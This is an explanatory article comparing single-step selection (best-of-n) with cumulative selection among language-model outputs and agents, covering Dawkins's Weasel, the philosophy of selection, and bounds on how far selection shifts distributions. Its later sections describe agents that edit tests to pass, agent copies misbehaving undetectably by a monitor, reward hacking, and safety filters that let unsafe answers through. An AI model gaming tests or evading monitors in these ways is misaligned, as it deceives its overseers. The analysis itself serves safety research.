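# Cumulative and single-step selection among AI outputs and agents

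## Single-step and cumulative selection

Selection, as in breeding or editing, means keeping some variants and discarding others. Single-step selection, or filtering, picks among variants without affecting which ones appear later. Cumulative selection repeats variation and selection, and the variants kept in one round change how likely different variants are in later rounds. The biologist Richard Dawkins made the distinction famous in the 1980s while explaining how complicated organs could arise from random mutation. It applies equally to the outputs of language models, because people now use both kinds of selection on them.

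Suppose somebody can make 100 calls to a language model to answer a hard question. They could ask the question 100 times, score the answers and keep the best. Or they could ask once, then use the other 99 calls to request revisions of the best answer so far, replacing it whenever a revision scores higher. The first 56 answers have no effect on the 57th in the first method, but they do in the second, because the prompt for the 57th includes the best of them.

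The two procedures differ in whether a selected answer affects the production of later ones. If the model ignored the draft and wrote a new answer from scratch each time, the revision loop would amount to keeping the best of 100 answers, with longer prompts. Cumulative selection doesn't guarantee improvement, because the scorer may reward the wrong thing or the revisions may all be worse than the draft. Stating the difference between the two procedures precisely requires knowing where a model's answers come from.

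### What a model draws from

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. Each answer is called a sample, or draw. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it is currently processing. The base model of a loop is the model the loop starts from, with fixed weights, whether or not its developer has already further trained it to follow instructions. Its base distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers in the starting context, before any selection.

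That distribution is too large to write out. If each token in a 200-token answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of one in 2^200, or roughly one in 10^60. The model will therefore almost never repeat a long answer word for word. But people rarely care about exact wording. They care about traits, such as whether a proof is correct, whether a program runs, or whether a reply contains a threat. The probability of a trait is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that have it, and a correct proof can take many forms.

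If one answer in a thousand has some trait, 100 independent draws will include it at least once about 9.5 per cent of the time. If one answer in a million has it, the chance is about 0.01 per cent. Drawing several answers and picking the best is known as best-of-n. The picking can't change these chances, because the draws already exist by then.

The weights also stay fixed in the revision loop, but the context changes, and this changes the distribution from which the next answer is sampled. A sentence that the model would almost never write in reply to the question alone may be quite likely once the draft contains the two sentences that come before it. A cumulative process can therefore occur without the model learning anything, because the accumulated changes are stored entirely in the text.

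### The Weasel and its waiting times

Dawkins introduced his standard illustration in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). A review of the book in the London Review of Books defined cumulative selection as "the building-up of large effects in many small stages". Each small change is probable enough by itself, but the combination is vastly improbable and comes about only because selection preserves each change until the next one arrives.

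Dawkins's illustration uses a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. A monkey at a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar has about one chance in 10^40 of typing those 28 characters on any attempt. Dawkins wrote a program that starts from a random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the target, and repeats the process from that copy. In a run that he printed, the program reached the phrase in its 43rd generation.

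Cumulative selection does not require breeding. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) replaces the batch of copies with a single combination lock of 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and drops the spaces from the phrase. Somebody spins the wheels and, in the cumulative versions, leaves the correct letters in place. Repeated revision of a single draft can also be cumulative, even without a population of drafts.

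L is the number of letters in the target (here 23), b is the size of the alphabet (26), and p is the chance that one spin puts the right letter on a given wheel (1/26).

With blind guessing, every wheel spins afresh on every try. All 23 must come right together, which has a chance of 1/b^L, and a near miss is worth nothing because the next spin destroys it. The expected waiting time is

T = b^L

tries, or 26^23. Arthur works this out at one try a second and gets about 10^25 years, around a quadrillion times the age of the universe.

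Now suppose that correct letters stay in place, but only from left to right: the M must be there before the E counts, the E before the T, and so on. The last letter still missing at any stage takes 1/p tries on average, so the naive total is L/p. That slightly overstates the wait, because a single spin sometimes settles two letters at once. After each letter falls into place there is a chance p that the next wheel happens to be right on the same spin, at no extra cost, and a chance 1 − p that a fresh wait of 1/p begins. Each letter after the opening one therefore adds (1 − p)/p tries, and the total comes to

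T = L/p − (L − 1).

For the Weasel phrase that is 598 − 22, or 576 tries. At one a second, the job takes a little under ten minutes.

Things go faster still if letters may fall into place in any order. While d letters are missing, each try has a chance of roughly dp of fixing one of them, so the wait for the next success is about 1/(dp). The early letters come quickly, since there are many ways to make progress, and the last one takes the full 26 tries on average. Adding up the waits from d = L down to d = 1 gives 1/p times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L. That sum is close to ln L + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant named after Euler and Mascheroni. Hence

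T ≈ (ln L + 0.577)/p,

which is about 97 tries for the 23 letters.

| Letters in the target | Blind guessing, at one try a second | Fixed in order | Fixed in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 10 years | 151 tries | about 62 tries |
| 12 | about 3 billion years | 301 tries | about 80 tries |
| 23 | about 10^25 years | 576 tries | about 97 tries |

How these times grow matters more than the times themselves. A 24th letter would multiply the blind wait by 26, but would add 25 tries to the ordered search and about one to the unordered search.

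More tries help blind guessing only a little, because the length of target it can find grows with the logarithm of the number of tries. A billion tries can be expected to find a target of about six letters. Arthur calculates that a billion guessers with a billion tries each would reach only 12 letters.

Fresh draws work well for finding things that aren't very rare, so holding on to partial successes isn't always quicker. It can easily be slower when the target is short and each round changes little. Arthur's simulations use a four-letter alphabet in which a wrong letter has only a one-in-ten chance of changing at each step, so p is 1/40. For a three-letter target, his formulas give 64 tries for blind guessing and 118 for the ordered search. For a four-letter target, the ordered search is quicker, at 157 tries against 256.

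Arthur also uses Lewis Carroll's word ladders to show that the ordered and unordered searches correspond to something real. If any string is allowed as an intermediate stage, HEAD can become TAIL in four single-letter changes, through TEAD, TAAD and TAID. If every stage must be an English word, the route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, which takes five. In biology, the counterpart of a valid word is a viable organism. Some pairs of words have no ladder between them, and the formulas for waiting times don't help in those cases. Someone revising a computer program faces a similar restriction if every intermediate version has to run.

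### What the Weasel leaves out

Evolution has no target, whereas the Weasel program compares each string with a phrase its programmer typed in beforehand. Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces better now, regardless of whether it might later lead to an eye or a wing. Dawkins called his own example misleading in this respect. Arthur defends using a target as a way to work backwards from something complicated that exists and ask how long it would have taken to get there from something simple. He adds that accepting any sensible 23-letter phrase as a success would be more realistic but much harder to analyse.

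Dawkins gave a better illustration of selection without a fixed target in the same book. His "biomorphs" are branching line drawings, each controlled by nine numbers that act as genes. The program shows a set of slightly altered offspring, and a person chooses one to be the parent of the next set. According to the London Review of Books, simple figures gave way to shapes that Dawkins named "scorpion", "tree frog" and "fox", none of which had been stored in the program. The selection was still artificial, because a person made each choice, but that person judged only the drawings on display. A user who repeatedly asks a model for variations on their favorite draft is doing much the same.

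The waiting times in both programs depend on the selector's ability to distinguish a slightly better variant from a slightly worse one. If a lock opened only on the full phrase and gave no sign before then, nobody would know which letters to hold. The figures of 576 and 97 tries also assume that a correct letter is never lost once found. Copying errors can cause correct letters to be lost, and above a certain rate they prevent accumulation altogether.

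Every string of 23 letters is equally likely on the lock, which is not true of a language model, and this difference matters for any estimate of rarity. Arthur calls an adaptation complex when a random search would take unreasonably long to find it. By that standard, a row of 23 As is just as complex as the line from *Hamlet*. The standard also depends on the starting point, since the same phrase is only 26 tries away when 22 letters are already in place.

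A language model's base distribution is far from uniform. Given the first half of Polonius's exchange with Hamlet about the cloud, a capable model will very probably produce "Methinks it is like a weasel" on the first draw, while most strings of 23 letters remain as improbable for it as for a monkey typing at random. So the length or intricacy of an output shows very little about whether cumulative selection was needed to produce it. To judge that, one has to know how probable the output was for the base model.

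A language model's revisions aren't blind either. The model samples them, so they vary, but it puts most of the probability on changes that make some sense, and it can respond to criticism in the prompt. Arthur reserves the term cumulative selection for random variation, and remarks that nobody learns French by speaking gibberish to French people until they reply. A revision loop is somewhere between random variation and deliberate learning. The Weasel formulas show why retention can make such a large difference, but they are a poor guide to how many calls a particular loop will need.

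### Sieves and lotteries

Dawkins's definition of cumulative selection is broader than his example. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, he describes selection as single-step when things are sorted once and for all, and as cumulative when they reproduce or the results of one sorting feed into another in some other way. The philosopher Karen Neander objected in *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995) that this definition includes processes that accumulate nothing.

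Her counterexample is a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober had described in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Balls of several sizes sit at the top of a closed cylinder. A series of meshes, each finer than the one above, divides the cylinder into levels, and shaking it sends the smallest balls to the bottom. Only balls that pass one mesh reach the next, so the result of one sorting feeds into another, as Dawkins's definition requires. If the balls measure from 1 to 10 millimetres and three meshes let through balls smaller than 8, 5 and 3 millimetres, the balls smaller than 3 millimetres end up at the bottom. Exactly the same balls would end up there if the last mesh were the only one.

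Neander counts selection as cumulative only if an earlier round changes the probable outcome of later rounds. The upper meshes don't do that, because the bottom mesh would have stopped any ball that they stop.

The criterion is harder to apply if the toy's upper level stops large balls and its lower level stops red ones. The result of the colour sort then depends on the size sort, because the colour sort alone would give a different result. Yet an inspector who checked size and colour together would end up with the same balls in a single pass, and going through the toy makes no ball smaller or less red. Neander's "probable outcome" therefore has to mean which variants arise, and not merely which existing variants are left for the next test. Arthur likewise argues that a progressive sieve filters a fixed population, while cumulative selection needs a continuing supply of new variation.

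This rules out many procedures that look cumulative. A developer might generate 100 programs, discard those that fail to compile, run tests on the rest, and have a second model rank those that pass. The winner of these three rounds may be excellent, but the selection is single-step because all 100 programs existed before the first round began. The same is true of a knockout tournament between the programs, or of any other number of rounds.

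Neander's example of what does satisfy her criterion is a rigged lottery. A winning ticket has seven numbers in the right positions, each between 1 and 30. She mistakenly gives the odds against a random ticket as 30^8; seven positions with 30 possibilities each give 30^7, or 21,870,000,000. In the honest lottery, buying a ticket with four correct numbers doesn't improve a player's chances next time, because the next ticket is a fresh draw at the same odds.

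In the rigged lottery, the player keeps every number that matches and redraws the rest. With four numbers in place, the next ticket has a one in 30^3, or one in 27,000, chance of matching the remaining three. The earlier rounds have improved the odds on that ticket by a factor of 810,000, which illustrates Neander's criterion numerically. The player also doesn't need to match all three at once, because partial matches are kept. With p equal to 1/30, the formulas for the lock give an expected 204 tickets from the start if the numbers must come in order, and about 76 if they may come in any order. A player who bought one ticket a second without keeping matches would wait nearly 700 years on average to win.

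### Sober and Neander on what selection explains

The dispute over a definition reflected a larger one about what natural selection can explain. Everyone involved agrees that it can explain why a population consists mostly of well-adapted individuals. Sober held that it explains only this. He compared selection to a reading test that children must pass to be admitted to a classroom. The test explains why the room contains only good readers, but not why any of these children can read, which is due to their parents, teachers and bedtime books. Similarly, Sober argued, selection may explain why most humans have opposable thumbs, but not why a particular human has one, which is due to inheritance and development. Philosophers call this the negative view of selection.

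Neander argued that selection also helps explain how the trait came to exist. Her example is a trait that needs two genetic changes, the second of which is useful only in an organism that already has the first. Both changes are chance mutations, but selection for the first increases the number of organisms in which the second can occur.

Suppose a population stays at a million and the second mutation occurs in one birth in a million. If a single organism carries the first mutation and leaves one offspring, the chance that the offspring has both is one in a million. If selection has already spread the first mutation through the whole population, the chance that at least one newborn has both is about 63 per cent. Selection made the combination likely to arise, although it did not cause the second mutation in that newborn. Nothing in the classroom example corresponds to this, because an admissions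 test doesn't increase the supply of children who can read.

Sober can grant the arithmetic and still say that no individual owes its trait to selection. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* sets out a fuller version of the case that shows how Neander would reply. In it, every member of a species has one parent and carries the genes A2, B2 and C2, which together produce a trait T. Their ancestors carried A1, B1 and C1. The genes changed one at a time, and selection spread each new sequence through the species before the next mutation occurred. Part of the explanation of why a particular organism has T is that it developed from those genes. Adding that it inherited them from its parent makes the explanation more complete. Neander then goes further back along the same causal chain, to the selection that made A2 common enough for B2 to be likely to arise alongside it, and then made A2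 and B2 together common enough for C2 to be likely to arise alongside them.

Whether that last step succeeds depends partly on metaphysics. To explain why a particular organism has T rather than lacks it, one must be able to say what would have counted as that same organism if history had gone differently. If an organism could only have come from its actual parents, then it would not have existed, with or without T, in a history where selection favoured some other lineage. Philosophers broadly agree that Sober's "no" needs a theory of identity of this sort. Helgeson, in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, argues that a "yes" needs one just as much. He also describes the dispute as conceptual, not empirical, so more data on natural selection would not end it.

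For AI outputs, the part of the dispute that matters is whether selection helped produce a trait or merely found it. That doesn't depend on identity, or whether this very answer could have been a different answer, and the two sides are closer on it than their labels suggest. According to Arthur, who leans towards Neander but doesn't think his own account depends on her being right, Sober accepted in his reply that cumulative selection is the basic mechanism by which adaptations arise from random variation.

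Keeping the best of 100 answers fits Sober's classroom example. The scorer explains why the user sees a good answer, but the answer is good because of the model, the prompt and luck. This account is incomplete for the revision loop, as Neander's two-gene example shows when adapted to it. Suppose a solution needs two features, each of which appears independently in one answer in a thousand, and the second earns credit only when the first is already present. Fresh draws would take a million answers on average to produce both features together. If the loop keeps an answer with the first feature and every revision preserves it, the expected number falls to 1,999. Within 100 calls, the chance of getting both rises from 0.01 per cent to about half of one per cent, which is still low but nearly fifty times higher. This requires a scorer that can recognise the first feature on its own. Otherwise,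 the loop won't favour that answer over any other, and most of the advantage disappears.

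## Picking the best of several outputs

In best-of-n, a model answers the same prompt n times from the same context, and a scorer gives each answer a number. The scorer may be a suite of tests, a person, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how good people would find an answer. Software returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest. If the user asks again the next day, the model starts from the same weights and the same prompt, so nothing carries over from the first n answers. Developers can carry something over by training the next model on the winning answers, but that training is not part of best-of-n.

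### The distribution of winners

Suppose the model's possible answers are ranked from worst to best, with no ties. For an answer y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw ranks no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it ranks strictly lower. Then F(y) − F⁻(y) is p(y), the probability of y in the base distribution.

Best-of-n returns something no better than y only if all n draws are no better than y, which has probability F(y)^n. By the same reasoning, it returns something strictly worse than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. Subtracting gives the chance that it returns y itself:

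P_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this for any model with finitely many possible answers and a scorer that never gives two answers the same score.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example of a model with three possible answers. From worst to best, their probabilities are 75, 20 and 5 per cent. Putting n = 10 into the formula changes these to 5.6, 54.2 and 40.1 per cent, which makes the best answer eight times as likely.

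### The factor-n bound

Best-of-n can return y only if y turns up among the n draws. Each draw has a chance p(y) of being y, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Mathematicians call this the union bound. Here it gives

P_n(y) ≤ n × p(y).

Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely. The same bound applies to the probability that an answer has a given trait. It doesn't depend on the scorer, so it holds whether the scorer is perfect, broken or malicious. An answer with probability zero stays at zero. In practice, very small probabilities matter more than exact zeros, since language models give nearly every string some chance.

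Suppose a model shows some behaviour in one answer in a billion, and a user runs best-of-n with n = 1,000 and a scorer that ranks this behaviour above everything else. The chance of getting it rises to one in a million. If a million people did the same, they would see the behaviour about once in total. A single user would need about 693 million draws for an even chance of seeing it.

Adding rounds doesn't remove this limit. If somebody ran best-of-1,000 a thousand times and picked the best of the winners, the result would be the best of a million draws, and the chance of getting the behaviour would be at most one in a thousand.

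Best-of-n is still powerful for traits that are only moderately rare. A behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws. Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner beats a fresh single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time by the scorer's own ranking, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n. At n = 1,000 the limit is 99.9 per cent, and best-of-n comes close to it when answers rarely repeat. Someone who saw only the winners might well think a better model had produced them.

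### How far the distribution moves

The factor-n bound applies to each answer separately, while KL divergence gives an average over answers. To calculate it, take an answer that best-of-n might return, find how many times likelier best-of-n has made it, and take the natural logarithm of that factor. The average of these logarithms, weighted by how often best-of-n returns each answer, is the divergence in nats. No factor exceeds n, so the divergence can't exceed log n. A sharper limit is

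KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from laying the ranked answers along a line from 0 to 1, each occupying a stretch as long as its probability. Drawing an answer then amounts to picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n picks the highest of n random points. The density of that highest point at position u is n·u^(n−1). If every stretch is so short that it is practically a point, this density is also the factor by which best-of-n has raised the answer's probability, so the divergence is

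∫ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For n = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits). The typical winner, in the sense of a geometric mean, is therefore about 368 times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

Many papers gave this formula as an exact equality. Beirami and colleagues disprove that with the example of a model that has two equally likely outputs and a scorer that prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the preferred output with probability 1 − 1/2^n, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. But the formula grows without limit as n increases, and gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

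The formula overshoots because the preferred output occupies the whole upper half of the line. The formula treats a point near the top of that half as much more favoured than one near the bottom, but both stand for the same output, which has only one probability. Averaging the density over an output's stretch of the line can only reduce the divergence. In the proof, the shortfall for each output is a KL divergence multiplied by a probability, so it can't be negative.

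The gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. The gap is negligible for a 200-token answer with a probability of around one in 10^60, but it matters for short factual questions. When Beirami and colleagues tried prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, the formula was already a loose bound at n = 20.

Best-of-n can make a rare behaviour much more likely while the divergence stays small. A behaviour whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million becomes a thousand times as likely, but it adds only about 0.000007 nats to the divergence because best-of-n still almost never returns it. For rare behaviours, the factor-n bound is therefore more useful than the divergence.

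### Tilting and soft best-of-n

Exponential tilting also favours high-scoring answers. It multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is a positive number called the temperature, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. A lower temperature favours high scores more strongly. The tilted distribution has the highest average score possible for its KL divergence from the base distribution. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat models, aims for this same distribution. Calculating the distribution directly is infeasible for a language model because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer.

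Best-of-n is a practical substitute. The density n·u^(n−1) equals n·e^((n−1)·log u), so when answers rarely repeat, best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt. The logarithm of an answer's rank is its score, and n − 1 takes the place of 1/λ. Only the order of the scores matters, so an answer that wins narrowly is treated the same as one that wins by a wide margin.

The two methods differ for rare answers. In theory, tilting with a low enough temperature can raise a top-scoring answer's probability from one in a billion to nearly one. But *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points out that using sampling to approximate a distribution that nearly always gives the best answer takes more than 1/p draws, where p is that answer's base probability. In this case, that is more than a billion draws. Neither method can produce an answer whose base probability is zero.

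Soft best-of-n makes the same n draws but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the draw's reward and λ is the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at very high temperatures the choice is almost uniform. At a fixed temperature, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

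For scores between 0 and 1, *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) bounds the divergence of soft best-of-n from the base distribution by log[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−1/λ))], where λ is the temperature. With n = 1,000, the bound is about 2.0 nats at a temperature of one half and 6.9 nats at a temperature near zero. The temperature therefore controls how strongly the scores count but not which answers are available. Soft best-of-n also returns one of n independent draws, so the factor-n bound still applies.

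### The chance of at least one success

If each draw succeeds with probability q, all n draws fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Coverage is researchers' term for the probability that at least one draw is a good answer. If each draw is independently good with a small probability q, coverage reaches 63 per cent at about 1/q draws and 95 per cent at about 3/q. The scorer still has to find the good answer among the draws.

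Benchmarks contain many problems, and q differs between them. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines it as the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over the problems. This average depends on how q is spread across the problems, as well as on its mean. If q is one half for every problem, ten answers per problem leave 0.1 per cent of the problems unsolved. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the same mean, they leave one in eleven unsolved. The first few answers solve most of the easy problems, so later gains have to come from the hard ones.

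When enough problems have a q near zero, the unsolved share after k draws falls only as the power law k^(−α), where α is smaller when there are more very hard problems. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many draws, or four times as many when α is one half. Correlation between draws lowers coverage further, and the model may be unable to solve some problems with any number of draws.

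Better models seem to gain more from repeated attempts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the negative logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, fell roughly as a power of k, the number of attempts per task. The fall was steeper for models trained with more compute.

Extending such curves beyond the data is risky. Suppose an evaluator takes one answer per problem and finds that half are right. The model may have a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, in which case ten draws would solve 99.9 per cent of them. It may instead always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, in which case ten draws would still solve only 50 per cent. Testing more problems with one answer each would not distinguish these cases. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026)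 proves more generally that n answers per problem determine only n numbers about the distribution of difficulty, however many problems are tested, and that pass@k for k larger than n can generally be determined only to within a range. A forecast can narrow that range only by assuming a shape for the distribution.

### Agents that try again

An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and reads the result before choosing the next. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt. Early steps in a trajectory affect later ones, sometimes greatly, but the whole trajectory can still be one draw. If every attempt starts with the same weights, prompt and machine state, then keeping the best of n trajectories is best-of-n, and all the bounds apply.

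Programmers often let an agent retry until its code passes the tests. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure, which they call rewind-and-repeat. If an attempt passes with probability w, the agent needs 1/w attempts on average. The accepted trajectories follow the base distribution restricted to those that pass, so each passing trajectory becomes exactly 1/w times as likely, and the divergence from the base distribution is log(1/w). With a pass rate of one in a thousand, the agent needs 1,000 attempts on average, each passing trajectory becomes 1,000 times as likely, and the divergence is 6.9 nats.

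Selection also leaves the relative frequencies of passing trajectories unchanged. Suppose an agent properly fixes a bug in one of every 1,000 attempts, and in two others it edits the tests so that they pass. Two thirds of the accepted trajectories will then be cheats, and repeating the procedure won't change that share.

Retrying does more than filter when an attempt leaves something for the next one to use, such as an error message in the context, a half-edited file or a note about what went wrong. Selection partway through an attempt also carries something over. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes n versions of the next passage, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the limit on the divergence then grows in proportion to the number of passages. With ten passages and n = 10, each passage can become up to ten times as likely,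 so the whole answer can become up to 10^10 times as likely. Ordinary best-of-10 generates about as much text but can make an answer at most ten times as likely. Getting close to the higher limit requires a scorer that can judge unfinished work.

Shutting down copies that misbehave is also a filter if their replacements start afresh. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, of which 90 misbehave conspicuously and ten misbehave in a way that its monitor can't detect. After the company shuts down the 90, all the remaining misbehaviour is undetectable. The shutdowns didn't cause it, because the same ten copies remain and their share has risen only from 0.100 to 0.101 per cent. If the company starts 90 new copies with the original weights and prompt, it should expect about one of them to misbehave, most likely conspicuously.

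The shutdowns haven't made the agents any better behaved or any sneakier. That could change if the company copied the surviving agents' memories into the replacements, rewrote the prompt after each incident, or trained on those agents' trajectories.

### When the scorer is wrong

The bound of n applies equally to answers that nobody wants. Suppose 89.9 per cent of a model's answers are mediocre and 10 per cent are good. The remaining 0.1 per cent are worthless, but they contain something that fools the scorer into ranking them above all the others. The formula for best-of-n then gives these chances for the returned answer:

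| Draws | Mediocre | Good | Worthless, but top-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 64.5% | 1.0% |
| 44 | 0.9% | 94.8% | 4.3% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The average score keeps rising down the table, but the chance of a good answer peaks at 44 draws and then falls sharply. A larger n made the batch more likely to include a bad answer that scores highly. The model hasn't learned to produce more of these answers, since it produced them at the same rate throughout.

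Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. They prove that as n grows, the average true quality under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. A developer who can check true quality on a sample of answers can therefore look for the peak and stop increasing n there.

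Best-of-n can suffer even when the scorer is wrong only about the top-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and used a score that matched true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. With the top 5 per cent reversed, a well-tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10 per cent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The setup was artificial, but they also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for the truth. There too, they found cases in which true quality rose with n and then fell.

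*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) splits the possible loss from best-of-n into two parts. The first comes from the risk that none of the n draws is good, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The second comes from the scorer's mistakes and grows with the square root of n.

The square root comes from the factor-n bound. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so if ε² is the scorer's average squared error on ordinary draws, the average squared error on winners is at most n·ε², and the typical error is at most ε√n. A scorer that is typically off by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be off by 0.1 on the winners of best-of-100. At n = 10,000, it could be off by 1, the full length of the scale. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the loss grows about as fast as √n.

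In experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, they also found that best-of-n with an open-source reward model first raised the accuracy of several language models and then lowered it as n grew. How soon performance starts to fall depends on the scorer. Aminian and colleagues had a small open model respond to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and selected among up to 256 responses. With the weaker of two reward models, harmlessness fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the drop.

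Adding a safety check before scoring doesn't necessarily help. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that discard answers a safety model rejects and then return the highest-scoring remaining answer. The safety model will let some unsafe answers through, and if those score well, the system will return one when n is large enough. If each accepted answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe and outscoring every safe answer, picking the best of 1,000 accepted answers returns an unsafe one 63 per cent of the time.

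The proposed remedies mostly give high scores less weight when the answer is unusual. Huang and colleagues developed a method that limits how far selection can favour answers that are rare in the base distribution, with a performance guarantee that doesn't weaken as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises that method as too conservative, because it also holds back slightly unusual answers that really are better. Its own method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowers an answer's score when the prediction fails. With this method, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as n grew. But rarity alone doesn't distinguish an excellent answer from one that the scorer wrongly rates highly, since both may be rare.

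## What it means to go beyond the base model's distribution

People sometimes claim that a loop took a model beyond its base distribution. This may be nearly impossible or quite ordinary, depending on which distribution they mean and what they mean by "beyond".

### Zero probability and practical reach

In the literal sense, an output is beyond a distribution if it is outside the support, meaning its probability is zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of zero. They compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since e to any finite power is positive, every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite string of tokens, including gibberish and proofs of theorems that nobody has proved yet.

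The main exception comes from the software that picks the tokens, which may cut off unlikely ones. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) describes two popular ways of doing this. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling allows only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen total probability. Under top-k with k = 50, a token ranked 51st can't appear. But the ranking depends on the context, so a revised draft may move that token into the top 50. A loop can therefore produce outputs outside the support of its starting context, but removing the cut-off also makes those outputs possible.

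It is more useful to ask whether an output is reachable by sampling, meaning that it is likely to appear at least once in a practical number of fresh draws. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It counts a question as accessible to a model only if the chance of a correct answer exceeds some threshold, since n draws will rarely include a success if the success rate is far below 1/n.

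Whether a behaviour is within reach therefore depends on the number of answers drawn. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers is practically out of reach for a person who draws 100, but a company whose model answers a billion queries should expect it about a thousand times.

It also depends on describing the trait before looking at the results. Almost any particular 200-token answer is extremely improbable, so a researcher who calculates the model's chance of writing a loop's exact final text will always conclude that the text was unreachable. The same test would give that result for an answer the model wrote on its first draw.

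### Three baselines

Even when the budget and the trait are settled, the loop's output could lie beyond what the model does in the starting context, beyond what it does in any context someone could write, or beyond what its weights can do in any context.

P(y | c) is the probability that the model gives output y in context c. The context is c₀ before the loop starts and c₁ after several rounds, when it contains the drafts, notes or error messages that the loop kept. With frozen weights the function P stays the same, but P(y | c₁) can be far larger than P(y | c₀). The loop can therefore leave the first baseline, but it can't leave the third, because c₁ is itself a context and the same weights produced the output in it.

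The third baseline credits the model with almost any text, because a capable model can repeat nearly anything pasted into its prompt. So it matters who supplied the content. If a user pastes in the solution, the result comes from the user, whereas if a loop keeps only the model's own drafts, the result comes from the model's samples and the scorer's choices among them.

The second baseline depends on what the prompt's writer knows. Someone can name the trick that solves a problem in a ten-word prompt, but only if they already know the trick. A fair version of this baseline therefore allows only prompts that people could write without having seen the loop's result.

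Training changes the weights and can move all three baselines. Researchers usually judge how far the baselines have moved by comparing pass@k before and after training.

### How far a prompt can raise a rare behaviour

A short prompt can greatly change the probability of a single token. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most probable continuation. They excluded the trivial case in which the prompt overrides the model and directly sets the output. On three open models with between 7 and 40 billion parameters, they succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were already most probable. Some of the least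 probable tokens became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

So a tiny probability in one context is poor evidence of the probability in other contexts. But an automatic search found these prompts, and a person might never think of them. The targets were also single tokens, and carrying out a plan takes many.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about whole behaviours. It treats a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. The weights apply to the text as a whole, so a prompt shifts them. If a sentence in the prompt is much more likely under the ill-behaved component than the well-behaved one, it raises the odds that the ill-behaved component will produce what follows, much as evidence raises the odds of a hypothesis.

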